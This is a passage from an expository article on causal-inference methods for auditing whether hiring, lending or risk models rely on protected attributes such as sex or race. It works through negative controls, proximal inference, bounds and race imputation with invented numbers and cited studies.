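An auditor can use this design if the model did not receive a signal for part of the logged period. For example, a software fault might have removed names from all applications for six weeks. The gap between men and women in those weeks estimates the contribution of everything except names, and a larger gap in the other weeks suggests that the model uses names. The comparison requires similar applicants in both periods and tests only for reliance on the missing signal.

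### A six-point gap

A valid control outcome does not establish how much of a gap it explains. In an invented example, a model recommends 36% of men and 30% of women for interview, a gap of six points. On an anonymously marked exam, 52% of the men and 47% of the women pass, a gap of five points. Subtracting the second gap from the first does not establish that the model's reliance on sex accounts for the remaining point.

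That is correct only if U affects both outcomes equally. The interview gap is τ + gb = 6 and the exam gap is gc = 5, so qualifications explain gb = 5 × b/c of the interview gap. The table shows three possibilities.

| Effect of U on the exam, compared with its effect on interviews | Points that qualifications explain | Points left for reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Half as strong | 10 | −4 |
| Equal | 5 | 1 |
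| Twice as strong | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The model favours women in the first row and has a substantial bias against them in the last, although the records are the same.

Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, call the assumption in the middle row additive equi-confounding. They warn that it is especially doubtful when the two outcomes have different scales, such as a yes-or-no decision and a continuous mark. Converting the marks to passes and fails does not solve the problem, because the size of the gap depends on the pass mark. If the marks follow a normal distribution, a five-point gap near the middle corresponds to a difference in averages of about an eighth of a standard deviation. If the pass mark is raised until only one applicant in ten passes, the gap falls to about two points. Subtraction would then attribute about four points to reliance instead of one, although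 the applicants' skills have not changed. The auditor should at least fix the pass mark in advance, perhaps so that the pass rate matches the interview rate, and report the result for a range of values of b/c.

With 2,000 men and 2,000 women, each of the two gaps also has a sampling margin of error of about three percentage points either way. The records would therefore be compatible with no reliance even if U affected both outcomes equally. If the log also contains a control exposure, a two-proxy correction can sometimes be used to estimate b/c, so that it need not be assumed.

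### How a sound-looking control can mislead

Penning de Vries and Groenwold argue that negative controls can lack both specificity and sensitivity. They can lack specificity because a control may show an association for reasons other than confounding, including how people came to be in the records. Suppose an earlier automated screen was harder on women, and only applicants who passed it took the exam. Even if the men and women who originally applied were equally skilled, the women who passed would be more skilled than the men on average and would do better in the exam. An auditor who took this result as typical of all applicants would conclude that women deserved more interviews at the first stage. Everyone in the main comparison should therefore also be in the control comparison.

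These control outcomes lack sensitivity because different sources of bias can cancel out. Suppose that men have stronger portfolios and women have stronger references, by the same amount. An exam that draws equally on both would show no gap, so the control result would be zero. But a model that gives portfolios twice the weight of references would recommend more men without using sex, so the main comparison would still be confounded.

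A null result from a finite sample cannot prove that the association is exactly zero, and Penning de Vries and Groenwold point out that a small bias in the control can accompany a large one in the main comparison. High statistical power to detect a small gap in W therefore does not guarantee high power to detect a small bias in D. A control can also reveal confounding that is too small to matter.

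Errors in the data usually make the gap measured by a control look smaller than it is. If a clerk enters 10% of exam results wrongly, swapping passes and fails at random, a true five-point gap in pass rates shrinks to four points.

Sanderson and colleagues simulated the effect of measurement errors on control exposures. They gave an exposure and its control the same hidden cause and no effect on the outcome. With accurate data, both had an apparent effect of 0.140, so the difference between them was correctly zero. When 10% of the control's values were wrong, its apparent effect fell to 0.093, which left a false difference of 0.046. When half of its values were wrong, which makes a yes-or-no variable pure noise, its apparent effect disappeared and the entire 0.140 looked like a real effect of the exposure. Putting the 10% error in the exposure instead produced a false difference in the opposite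 direction. They advise against using control exposures to calculate the size of an effect, and recommend treating them as one piece of evidence among several. An auditor who uses a late monitoring form as Z should expect some errors in it, because applicants may fill it in carelessly or the employer may guess the missing answers.

### Treating the forbidden attribute as an outcome

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a test that needs no separate control variable. A model meant to predict success at law school should predict success better than it predicts race or sex. If it doesn't, it may be a model of the wrong thing. The forbidden attribute A takes the place of a control outcome, but the test does not rely on the no-effect condition.

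The auditor needs the model's scores, the attribute and one or more legitimate outcomes, all of which must be yes-or-no variables. The test has three stages:

- Using a separate part of the data, fit a logistic regression from the score to each outcome, including A. This step, known as Platt scaling, turns the score into a probability for each outcome.
- For each person and each outcome, calculate a loss. One option is log loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. Confident mistakes therefore cost the most.
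- With one legitimate outcome, test whether the loss for A tends to be higher than the loss for that outcome. With several, rank the losses within each person from lowest to highest and average the rank of A. With three legitimate outcomes this average would be 2.5 if A were no different from the others. Shuffling the losses within each person shows how far it could depart from 2.5 by chance.

The model passes if its loss for A is significantly higher. Any other result is inconclusive, because either a small sample or a faulty model can produce it.

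Coston tried the test on a logistic regression that predicts whether a student's first-year law school grades will be above the median. The model's only inputs are the student's undergraduate grades and law school admission test score. The table shows how well the model's scores predict five outcomes.

| Outcome | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Race (white or non-white) | 0.89 |
| Passing the bar exam | 0.76 |
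| Final law school grades | 0.65 |
| First-year grades, the model's target | 0.63 |
| Gender | 0.50 |

The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of students and the best-predicted for 2.4%. It did not pass for race, which was the best-predicted for 91% and the worst-predicted for 5%. Coston concludes that this raises serious concerns about the model's validity.

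The result for race is much less informative than it looks, because 93% of the sample is white. Someone who knew only that percentage could forecast a 93% chance of being white for every student. The log loss would be 0.07 for each white student and 2.66 for each other student, or about 0.25 on average. For an outcome that splits the students evenly, such as being above the median, the best constant forecast has a loss of 0.69. A useless model that gave everyone the same score would therefore predict race better than any other outcome for 93% of students and worse than any other for 7%, provided that fewer than 93% passed the bar. Coston found similar figures, 91% and 5%.

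The AUROC does not have this problem, because it does not depend on how common each group is. A value of 0.89 is good evidence that the scores encode race, at least in this dataset, which is missing records, particularly for non-white applicants. But both inputs measure academic achievement, and the AUROC cannot show whether the model uses them as anything else. A better test would compare how much the model improves on a constant forecast for each outcome.

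Coston's second example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, with data from Broward County, Florida. The first test checked whether the scores do more than pick out young people. They predicted re-arrest within two years with an AUROC of 0.70 and being under 25 with an AUROC of 0.69. COMPAS failed the test, with a p-value close to 1, even though its AUROC was slightly higher for re-arrest. Unequal group sizes may explain this result too. Among the quarter of defendants with the highest scores, 31% were under 25 and 68% were re-arrested, so youth was the rarer outcome and probably easier to forecast with a constant.

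The p-value for race was 0.0255. Coston had already used part of the error allowance on age, so the threshold for race was a stricter 0.025, which the model narrowly missed. If Coston had tested race first, the threshold would have been 0.05 and the model would have passed with the same p-value. Coston also stresses that re-arrest is a poor measure of crime, partly because the police are more likely to arrest some groups than others for the same conduct, so a model could pass by accurately predicting a biased outcome.

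A model can also pass while using the attribute. One of the invented screeners at the start marked down every woman who applied but still recommended equal shares of men and women, because the women had stronger portfolios. Its decisions predict sex no better than chance, but they do predict who has a strong portfolio, and so probably who would do well in the job. With enough data, this screener would pass.

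### Manufactured controls and automated searches

If no natural control exposure exists, the auditor can make one. Wyss, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning LASSO Models for Propensity Score Weighting*, developed a method for medical databases that can be adapted to an audit. The auditor models the probability that an applicant is a woman from the recorded qualifications, then sets the real women aside. The auditor randomly labels each remaining man "woman" or "man", with the odds of "woman" proportional to the estimated odds that an applicant with his qualifications is a woman. The labels are therefore related to qualifications much as sex is, but they cannot have affected any decision. The auditor then runs the main analysis on the men, with the artificial label in place of sex. If this analysis shows an effect, it does not properly adjust for the recorded qualifications.

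Synthetic controls can reveal problems that standard checks miss. In one simulation, Wyss and colleagues adjusted for 1,000 recorded characteristics, 100 of which mattered. Afterward, every characteristic differed between the groups by less than 0.1 standard deviations, a common threshold for adequate balance. The estimated effect was still badly biased, especially in smaller samples, and the synthetic controls detected this bias. They tended to underestimate it, but by less in larger samples.

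Because the labels depend only on recorded characteristics, a synthetic control can show that an analysis is bad but cannot detect confounding by U. For example, if men's and women's portfolios differ but the log omits portfolios, the artificial groups' portfolios will differ only as much as the recorded characteristics predict.

Another approach is to let the data pick out the controls. Kummerfeld, Lim and Shi (2024), in *Data-driven Automated Negative Control Estimation (DANCE)*, search for sets of three variables that have no causal link with the exposure, the outcome or one another, and that vary together only because of U. If W₁, W₂ and W₃ are such a set and the relations are linear, their covariances should satisfy

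Cov(W₁, W₃) × Cov(W₂, A) = Cov(W₂, W₃) × Cov(W₁, A)

because each side is the product of the same four links to U. There are three equations of this kind with A and three with D. The algorithm keeps a set only if the data are consistent with all six, and then uses pairs from the surviving sets to estimate the effect.

In a simulation with seven candidate variables, only 12 of the 35 possible sets were valid. Using every candidate without a check gave an average bias of 14.6% of the true effect in samples of 3,000, and the 95% intervals contained the true effect only 5% of the time. With the search, the bias was 0.2% and the intervals contained the true effect 93% of the time. However, the simulated data came from the kind of model the method assumes, with linear relations and a single hidden cause.

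A hospital study tested the method on real data from 5,735 critically ill patients. Those who received a catheter to monitor the heart survived 1.29 fewer days out of 30 than similar patients without one, with a 95% interval of 0.75 to 1.83. The search found 43 sets of controls among 72 recorded characteristics, and the corrected estimate was 0.19 fewer days, with an interval from 1.50 fewer to 1.12 more. Nobody knows the true effect, so it is unclear which estimate is closer. The search most often selected a history of brain disease and a history of bleeding in the upper gut as the pair of controls, but that pair alone gave an interval more than 20 days wide.

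The main difficulty for an auditor is the assumption of a single hidden cause. Suppose that three typing tests all reflect typing speed, while the model also rewards portfolios that the auditor cannot see. Because portfolios do not affect the typing tests, the tests could satisfy all six equations and still give the auditor no information about the confounding that portfolios cause. The search can reject variables with unwanted causal links, but it cannot establish that the remaining variables share the relevant bias. The method of Kummerfeld and colleagues also requires at least three valid controls, and many hiring logs will not contain even one.

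### CONDOR, a test for rankings

Some models produce a ranked list instead of separate decisions. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a test called CONDOR that checks whether such a ranking depends on A after adjustment for legitimate features. It measures how similar each pair of people is in their features, in A and in rank. It then removes the similarity in A and in rank that the features can explain, and scores how strongly the remainders are associated, from 0 to 1. To judge whether the score could be due to chance, the auditor repeatedly draws artificial values of A from a model that predicts A from the features, and counts how often they produce a score at least as high as the real one.

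Ferrara ran a negative control on the method itself by replacing A with random noise in two datasets. CONDOR correctly detected no dependence, while two of the three older methods compared did detect one. Because random noise is unrelated to anyone's qualifications, this control shows that the procedure avoids one kind of false alarm but does not test how it handles confounding.

Sensitivity is harder to judge. In one experiment, Ferrara ranked COMPAS defendants by mixing a score based on legitimate features with a score based on protected attributes. When the protected score had less than half the weight, CONDOR reported no influence from the protected attributes. Ferrara counts this as correct, even though the formula included those attributes. When Ferrara applied CONDOR to outcomes recorded in five real datasets, it found no influence for most attributes and a direct influence of race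 in a US census dataset. The true influences in those datasets are unknown, so these results do not test CONDOR's accuracy.

CONDOR's causal interpretation assumes that whoever made the ranking saw only the recorded features and A. If the ranking also reflects a portfolio that is missing from the log, and portfolios differ by sex, the test can report a direct influence of sex when there is none. Even with complete records, CONDOR will miss the influence of first names if the auditor counts them among the legitimate features, just as a regression that adjusts for all of X does.

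## Estimating reliance when qualifications are hidden

We could not tell from the exam how much of the six-point interview gap came from qualifications, because we did not know the ratio b/c. With a control exposure, we can estimate this ratio. The method is called proximal causal inference because it uses proxies of U in place of U. *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2016) shows when the method is valid, and *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* (Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and colleagues, 2020) turns it into a practical procedure.

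*Identifying Interventional Joint Distributions via Extended Bridge Functions* (Schott, 2026) illustrates the two controls with an influenza vaccine study in which the hidden confounder is how much people care about their health. The control outcome is traumatic injuries, which the vaccine cannot prevent. The control exposure is the number of cancer screenings, which affects neither injuries nor respiratory infections. Health-conscious people probably have more screenings and fewer injuries, so both variables carry information about the confounder.

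Suppose a hiring audit's log contains marks from two tests of the skills that the model rewards. W is the anonymously marked exam. Z is a test that a training provider gave on another day, and its marks were not given to the model or the exam's markers. A late monitoring form would be a poor Z because the regression already includes recorded sex, so an applicant's sex on a second form adds almost no information about qualifications.

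### Two controls and four coefficients

Let A be 1 for men and 0 for women, and let D be the model's score out of ten. As before, τ is the effect of A on D, b is the effect of U on D, and c is the effect of U on W. Suppose that effects add up and that, among applicants with a given sex and a given mark on Z, the average of U is gA + kZ plus a constant. Here g is the difference in qualifications between men and women with the same Z. Putting this average in place of U gives, apart from constants,

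- average D = (τ + bg)A + bkZ
- average W = cgA + ckZ

Two ordinary regressions estimate all four coefficients. Dividing the coefficients of Z gives bk/ck, or b/c, which is the missing ratio. Multiplying it by cg, the coefficient of A on W, gives bg, which is the confounding. Therefore

τ = (A on D) − (A on W) × (Z on D) / (Z on W)

where "A on D" means the coefficient of A in the regression for D, and so on. Miao and colleagues give this formula for normally distributed data.

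Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Regression | Coefficient of A | Coefficient of Z |
|---|---|---|
| Model's score, D | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Exam mark, W | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The ratio is 0.8/0.4 = 2, so the estimate is 1.3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.3. Men score 1.3 points higher than women with the same Z, and hidden qualifications account for 1 point of that difference.

Two-stage least squares gives the same answer. The auditor first regresses W on A and Z to get the predicted marks, Ŵ = 0.5A + 0.4Z, then regresses D on A and Ŵ, which gives 0.3A + 2Ŵ. Standard software for instrumental variables can run both stages and calculate a confidence interval that allows for the error in the first. The auditor includes any recorded qualifications in both regressions as ordinary adjustments.

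Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues warn that skipping the first stage and adjusting for the exam mark itself generally leaves some bias, even if the auditor also adjusts for Z. Each mark is a noisy measure of U, so men and women with identical marks can still differ in their qualifications.

### How the estimate breaks

Suppose the exam's markers recognized some handwriting and gave men 0.2 extra marks. The coefficient of A on W rises to 0.7 and the estimate becomes 1.3 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.1, so a screener that favours men appears to favour women slightly.

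Now suppose the markers were fair, but the training provider's mark reached the model, which gave it a weight of 0.2. The coefficient of Z on D rises to 1.0 and the ratio to 2.5. The estimate is then 1.3 − 0.5 × 2.5 = 0.05, which is close to zero even though the model's reliance is real.

Biased marking causes an error equal to the extra marks times b/c. If the model reads Z, the error is its weight on Z times g/k. Both errors therefore grow with the strength of the confounding. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (Huang and McCartan, 2025) derives a more general version and concludes that hidden confounding amplifies violations of the method's other assumptions. This is a problem because strong confounding is the reason for using the method. The paper recommends calculating the smallest total violation that would overturn a finding. In a simple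 version of this calculation for the example, an estimate of 0.3 could arise without any reliance if the markers had taken 0.15 marks from every man.

An auditor can often rule out biased marking or a leak of Z by investigating how the employer ran the tests. *Bias Formulas for Violations of Proximal Identification Assumptions* (Cobzaru, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) covers two problems that are harder to rule out. One is an extra cause that W and Z share. For example, good exam technique might raise the marks on both tests without affecting the model's score. If it adds 0.1 to the coefficient of Z on W, the ratio falls to 1.6 and the estimate rises to at least 0.5. The other is a part of U that neither test reflects. If men's stronger portfolios add 0.3 points to their average score and the tests do not measure portfolios, the estimate will be 0.3 even if the model does not use sex.

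If two controls could each play either role, the auditor can swap them and repeat the analysis. Shi did this with the heart-catheter data, using blood acidity and blood sodium as the controls. The catheter appeared to reduce survival by 0.44 days in one arrangement and 0.40 days in the other, and Shi took this agreement as verification of the causal graph.

Swapping the roles of the two tests is a useful check in the hiring example. A may affect a control exposure, and a control outcome may affect D. The swap would therefore restore the correct estimate of 0.3 if the markers favoured men or the model read the provider's mark. The auditor could tell from a large disagreement between the estimates that something was wrong, though not which estimate to believe. But missing portfolios would add 0.3 to both estimates, so agreement is much weaker evidence than Shi suggests. In the catheter data,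 averaging over all the control pairs that Shi's search selected gave a reduction of 0.71 days, so the choice of pair mattered more than the order.

### Bridge functions

Many decisions are yes or no, and effects on them are rarely additive. The general method replaces the ratio b/c with a bridge function, h. This function of the control outcome stands in for the effect of hidden qualifications on the decision.

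The invented screener that rewards portfolios shows how it works. Without using sex, it recommended 60% of applicants with strong portfolios and 20% of the others, which came to 40% of men and 32% of women because half of the men but only 30% of the women had strong portfolios. Suppose that 90% of applicants with strong portfolios pass the exam and 10% of the others do. For the second test, the figures are 70% and 10%. An auditor who cannot see the portfolios would find these rates:

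| Group | Second test, Z | Recommended, D | Passed the exam, W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Passed | 55% | 80% |
| Men | Failed | 30% | 30% |
| Women | Passed | 50% | 70% |
| Women | Failed | 25% | 20% |

For each sex, the auditor looks for two recommendation rates, one for applicants who pass the exam and one for those who fail, whose weighted averages match the observed rates. Among men, recommendations rise by 25 percentage points when the exam pass rate rises by 50, so the rate for those who pass must be 50 points higher than the rate for those who fail. The rates are therefore 65% for a pass and 15% for a fail, since 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 15 = 55 and 0.3 × 65 + 0.7 × 15 = 30. The same two rates fit the women's data.

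If men and women apply in equal numbers, 42% of all applicants pass the exam. Averaging the bridge function over all of them gives 0.42 × 65 + 0.58 × 15 = 36% for both sexes. This correctly removes the eight-point gap, whereas comparing men and women with the same results on both tests would still leave a gap of about 2.4 points.

Miao and colleagues write the calculation with matrices. For men it is

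```
                [ 0.80  0.30 ] ⁻¹   [ 0.42 ]
[ 0.55  0.30 ]  [ 0.20  0.70 ]      [ 0.58 ]   =  0.36
```

The row on the left contains men's recommendation rates for each result on Z. Each column of the square matrix contains men's exam results for one result on Z, and the column on the right contains the exam results of all applicants. Multiplying the row by the inverse matrix gives the bridge function's values, 0.65 and 0.15. If men's exam results did not vary with Z, the matrix would have no inverse and the method would fail.

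In general, the auditor looks for a function h that satisfies the bridge equation

E[D | A, Z] = E[h(W, A) | A, Z]

and then calculates

E[D(a)] = E[h(W, a)]

where E means an average and E[D(a)] is the average decision that group a would receive if it had the same mix of hidden qualifications as the whole pool. In the linear example, h(W, A) is 0.3A + 2W plus a constant.

The proof by Shpitser, Wood-Doughty and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021), in *The Proximal ID Algorithm*, has three main steps:

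1. Take the applicants in group a with a particular value of Z. They are a mixture of people with different qualifications. Neither the decision nor W depends on Z once U and A are fixed, so Z matters only because it changes the mixture.
2. At each level of U, take the difference between the average decision and the average of h. By the bridge equation, this difference averages to zero in every one of these mixtures. If the mixtures vary enough, the difference must be zero at every level of U.
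3. The function h therefore matches the average decision at every level of qualifications. W does not depend on A once U is fixed, so averaging h over everyone's W gives the average decision for everyone's mix of U.

The requirement that the mixtures vary enough is called completeness. It means that every kind of difference in hidden qualifications must show up in the controls. If all the variables are categorical, W and Z must each have at least as many categories as U. A pass-or-fail test can therefore be enough when applicants differ only in whether their portfolios are strong or weak. If strong or weak references also matter separately, there are four types of applicant, and two pass-or-fail tests are generally not enough. Recording test marks in more bands helps only if the types differ in how often they fall into each band.

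The log can't be used to determine how many types there are. Describing U in more detail makes it more plausible that nothing else confounds the comparison, but it also makes completeness less plausible, as Cobzaru and colleagues point out. They prove that completeness fails in their model when U has two independent, normally distributed components and there is only one W and one Z. The estimate might still be right by luck, for example if portfolios and references affected the exam in the same proportions as they affect the decision.

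The auditor can sometimes test for reliance even when Z has too few categories to estimate how large the reliance is. Suppose there are three types of applicant, the exam has three grades and Z is pass or fail. If decisions depend only on qualifications, one bridge function with three values must fit all four combinations of sex and Z. Miao and colleagues provide a test of whether any such function fits. If none does, the decision differs between men and women with equal qualifications, provided the controls meet their other conditions.

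With continuous marks, the bridge equation can be ill-posed, meaning that small errors in the estimated averages can produce large errors in h. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues avoid this by choosing a simple form for h in advance, such as a straight line. This makes the estimate stable, but biased if the form is wrong.

### What the estimate means when the model never received A

In the linear example, men score 0.3 points higher than women with the same hidden qualifications, as far as the two tests reflect those qualifications. This is a group difference, because nobody assigned sex to the applicants and the model never received it.

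The derivation uses only the average of U for each combination of A and Z, so it holds even if U is a mediator. In that case, the estimate leaves out any gap in scores that arises because sex affects qualifications.

The estimate does not show which cue produced the 0.3-point difference, which might come from first names, hobbies or a women's college. It also does not show that the model used a signal of sex. Suppose men write longer résumés and the model rewards length itself, by the same amount for both sexes. This could produce the whole difference, and replacing every woman's name with a man's would not change the scores. The estimate can also be zero when the model does rely on signals of sex, because a preference for men's names might cancel a preference for hobbies more common among women.

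The auditor must also know each applicant's A, which many logs do not record.

### Weak controls

The ratio of coefficients is unstable when its denominator, the coefficient of Z on W, is close to zero. In the portfolio example, the exam pass rate is 50 points higher among people who pass the second test. With 2,000 men and 2,000 women, the corrected gap has a margin of error of about three points, about the same as the raw gap's. If the difference in exam pass rates were five points, the margin would be about ten points. A weak Z also magnifies the error from a leak. In the linear example, if the model uses Z, reducing k from 0.4 to 0.1 would increase the error from 0.25 to 1.0.

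*Simultaneous Inference for Proximal Causal Learning with Weak Proxies* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures the strength of a pair of controls by the smallest singular value of a matrix that links functions of Z to functions of W. When this value is close to zero, very different bridge functions fit the data almost equally well. The method combines the bridge function with a second function, based on Z, that reweights the applicants in each group. The bias then depends on the product of the errors in the two functions, so a small error in one limits the bias from an error in the other.

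They tested confidence bands for group differences across a whole distribution of scores, including at the median and the extremes. In 12 simulated settings, a standard method's 95% bands contained the true differences only 68.4% to 89.2% of the time. Their own bands did so at least 99.8% of the time and were about 20% wider than ideal ones. This is a clear improvement, but the simulated controls were valid, and wider bands don't correct for a Z that the model uses.

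Collecting several weak controls may help. *GMM with Many Weak Moment Conditions and Nuisance Parameters* (2025) extends the linear method to one control outcome and many weak control exposures, all of which must be valid.

### Controls that may be invalid

If some candidates are probably invalid but nobody knows which, the auditor can calculate an estimate from each and look for agreement. Suppose five candidates for Z give 0.28, 0.30, 0.31, 0.05 and 0.90. The median is 0.30, and the two extreme values barely affect it. *Adaptive Proximal Causal Inference with Some Invalid Proxies* (2025) develops a median-based estimator that requires more than half of the candidates to be valid. In an audit, invalid candidates may well come in groups. If an employer attached a file with three of the five test marks to every application, the model could have read all three, and the median would probably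 be wrong.

*Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* (2025) requires only that at least a specified number of candidates for Z are valid, and that number need not be a majority. The auditor does not have to identify the valid ones but does have to justify the number, which can be difficult because a candidate can fail by affecting either the decision or the control outcome.

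All these methods require the auditor to decide in advance which variables could serve as W and which as Z. *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung, 2026) removes this requirement. Suppose a log contains marks for an exam, a work sample and a structured interview. The method sets the exam aside and condenses the other two marks and any recorded qualifications into a summary. It chooses the summary so that, among applicants with the same summary, neither the exam mark nor the recorded qualifications help to predict sex. It then compares the decisions for men and women with the same summary. The idea is that if these men and women still differed in their hidden qualifications, their exam marks would differ too.

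The exam may affect the decision, and the other marks may be related to both sex and the decision. But sex may affect the exam mark only through U and the other variables, and the exam must reflect every hidden difference that matters to the decision. A typing test would not reflect all of these differences. The auditor must also keep first names out of the recorded qualifications. Otherwise the summary would have to include most of the information about sex, leaving few comparable men and women.

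If nobody knows which mark to set aside, Jung's algorithm, PROBE, tries every way of dividing the marks. It discards the divisions that fail the balance check and chooses the most common estimate among the rest. In Jung's example, three groups of proxies can be divided in six ways. Four pass the check and give estimates of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.3, so PROBE chooses 1. The true value only has to appear more often than any other value, even if it appears in less than half of the remaining divisions. However, the divisions reuse the same marks, so two matching estimates may share the same flaw.

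PROBE recovered the known effect in simulations where the proxies were single numbers, lists of numbers or images. Real data rarely balance exactly, and Jung proves an upper limit on the resulting bias. The limit is proportional to how much the set-aside mark and the recorded qualifications still help to predict A, but it also contains a factor that cannot be estimated from the data.

Saha and colleagues (2026), whose work Jung discusses, also do not need the proxies to have assigned roles. They require three proxies that are independent of one another given U, and U must be categorical.

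### Bounds instead of an estimate

When completeness is doubtful, the auditor can estimate a range for the reliance instead of a single value. *Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables* (Ghassami, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) derives bounds that require a suitable bridge function to exist but do not require the auditor to find it.

Their results apply to the screener that rewards portfolios. If men had the same qualifications as women, the screener would recommend 32% of them, the same as its actual rate for women. The table shows what the auditor could conclude about this share from the rates in the log.

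| Controls | Men recommended, with women's qualifications | Men's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Exam, W, alone | 27% to 53% | −5 to 21 points |
| Second test, Z, alone | 30% to 55% | −2 to 23 points |
| Both, even if sex affects W and the model reads Z | 16% to 64% | −16 to 32 points |

The bounds from Z are the recommendation rates for men who failed the second test and men who passed it. To calculate the bounds from W, the auditor compares exam results by sex. Women are 0.68 times as likely as men to pass and 1.32 times as likely to fail, and multiplying men's 40% recommendation rate by these ratios gives 27% and 53%. The range in the last row allows for both failures that spoiled the linear estimate, but it is so wide that it would rarely be useful.

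All three ranges include zero, so none would support an accusation of reliance. The ranges still assume that a non-negative bridge function exists for W and that a similar function, which reweights the applicants, exists for Z. Two pass-or-fail tests may not meet these requirements if there are four types of applicant. Ghassami and colleagues suggest calculating bounds from each available control and keeping the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound, which is safe only if every control is valid.

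In *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) use neither W nor Z. They ask whether people with the same need receive a scarce resource at the same rate, where need means that the person would suffer a bad outcome without the resource. Nobody can observe what would have happened to recipients without it, so the method uses records from before the resource became available, which show how often people with given characteristics suffered the outcome when nobody received it.

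This information can limit the range of possible answers no matter how strong the hidden confounding is. Suppose 90 of 100 patients would die without treatment and doctors treat 50. At most ten of those 50 would have survived anyway, so the doctors treated between 40 and 50 of the 90 who needed it, or 44% to 56%.

Byun and colleagues applied the method to Paxlovid, a COVID-19 drug, using a US database with 7.1 million confirmed cases. With no limit on confounding, the bounds were useless because deaths were rare, and rarer than treatment. They then assumed that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the chance of treatment differed by at most a factor of γ between those who would die without the drug and those who would survive without it. Black patients who would have died without treatment had a lower treatment rate than similar white patients for any γ up to 1.11, and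 than Asian patients for any γ up to 1.21.

To judge whether these limits were large, the researchers calculated the same factor for diabetes, a known risk for severe COVID-19, and got 1.09. They conclude that a hidden factor would have to be more influential than diabetes to explain the disparities. The comparison reasonably supports this conclusion for the difference between Black and Asian patients. But for Black and white patients, 1.11 is barely above 1.09, and several hidden factors together could have more influence than diabetes alone.

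Unlike negative controls, this method does not require the auditor to find a variable that the model never read. But it does require the relation between recorded characteristics and need to stay the same after the resource arrives. It also measures a disparity in outcomes, not reliance, and the disparity could arise because Black patients live further from the clinics that prescribe the drug.

The method suits decisions about medicines or housing assistance, where the relevant outcome is what happens to people who get no help. In hiring and lending, the relevant outcome is what happens to people who are selected. An employer, for example, learns who can do the job only by hiring them. An auditor would need records from a time when the employer hired every applicant or gave each one a trial, and few employers have ever done that.

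## Auditing when the forbidden attribute was never recorded

Most of the methods described so far require the auditor to know each applicant's forbidden attribute A, and often nobody recorded it. Many employers never ask about religion or disability. US lenders record race for mortgages but generally aren't allowed to collect it for credit cards or car loans.

### Guessing race from a surname and an address

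Auditors usually impute A, which means predicting it from other information about the person. US regulators and health researchers have done this with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods. Suppose that half of the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and that a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in a certain neighbourhood. Someone with that surname and address then has a 75% probability of being Black, provided that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. In 2013, a BISG analysis by the CFPB supported a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans.

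The auditor can use these probabilities to label people or to weight them. Labelling assigns people to a group if their probability of belonging to it exceeds a threshold, such as 50% or 80%, and drops everyone else. Weighting counts each person toward each group in proportion to their probability, so the person above adds 0.75 to the count of Black applicants and 0.25 to the count of white applicants.

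Suppose the North district has 80 white applicants and 20 Black applicants, and the South has 20 white and 80 Black. The auditor knows only these totals and each applicant's district, so labelling means counting everyone in the North as white and everyone in the South as Black. The table shows the white applicants' advantage in percentage points.

| What the model does | True gap | Gap from labels | Gap from weights |
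|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends 60% in the North and 20% in the South, regardless of race | 24 | 40 | 24 |
| Recommends 60% of white and 20% of Black applicants, regardless of district | 40 | 24 | 14 |
| Same as the first row, but with 10 points added for Black applicants | 14 | 34 | 20 |

In the first row, the model and the imputation use the same cue. Labelling overstates the gap because it measures the difference between districts, and many applicants live in a district where the other group predominates. In the second row, the model responds to something the auditor cannot see, perhaps first names, and both methods understate the gap.

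*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) proves that, if the race probabilities are accurate, weighting is wrong only when white and Black applicants with the same imputation cues have different average outcomes. It underestimates the gap if the white applicants do better and overestimates it if they do worse. Weighting would therefore be correct if the imputation used all of the model's inputs, since applicants with the same inputs get the same decision. But this would require the probability that an applicant is Black given their full résumé, which census data can't provide because they don't include résumés.

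They tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications that included race. They imputed race from the census tract alone, because the public data omit surnames. Labelling overestimated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, mainly because Black and Hispanic applicants had lower approval rates in tracts where their own group was concentrated. The error grew with the threshold, and at 90% the rule left 63% of applications without a label. A lower threshold gave better results only because two errors offset each other. Weighting underestimated the same gaps, because in most tracts white applicants had higher approval rates than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

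An auditor with good reason to expect that pattern can treat the weighted gap as a cautious minimum. But it is a poor test for hidden reliance, because it understates the true gap most when the model uses signals that the imputation omits. In the second row of the table, it misses almost two-thirds of the gap.

### Bounds from two separate datasets

The auditor can also calculate every gap that is consistent with the records. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) consider an auditor with two datasets that share some cues. One contains decisions and the other contains race, but nothing links individuals across the two.

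In the first row of the table, the model recommends 60 people in the North. Only 20 Black applicants live there, so at least 40 of the 60 must be white, and all of them could be. In the South, any number of the 20 people recommended could be white. Across both regions, the model recommends between 40 and 80 of the 100 white applicants, and the remaining 0 to 40 recommendations go to Black applicants, so the gap is between 0 and 80 points. For the second row, the same calculation gives −16 to 64 points.

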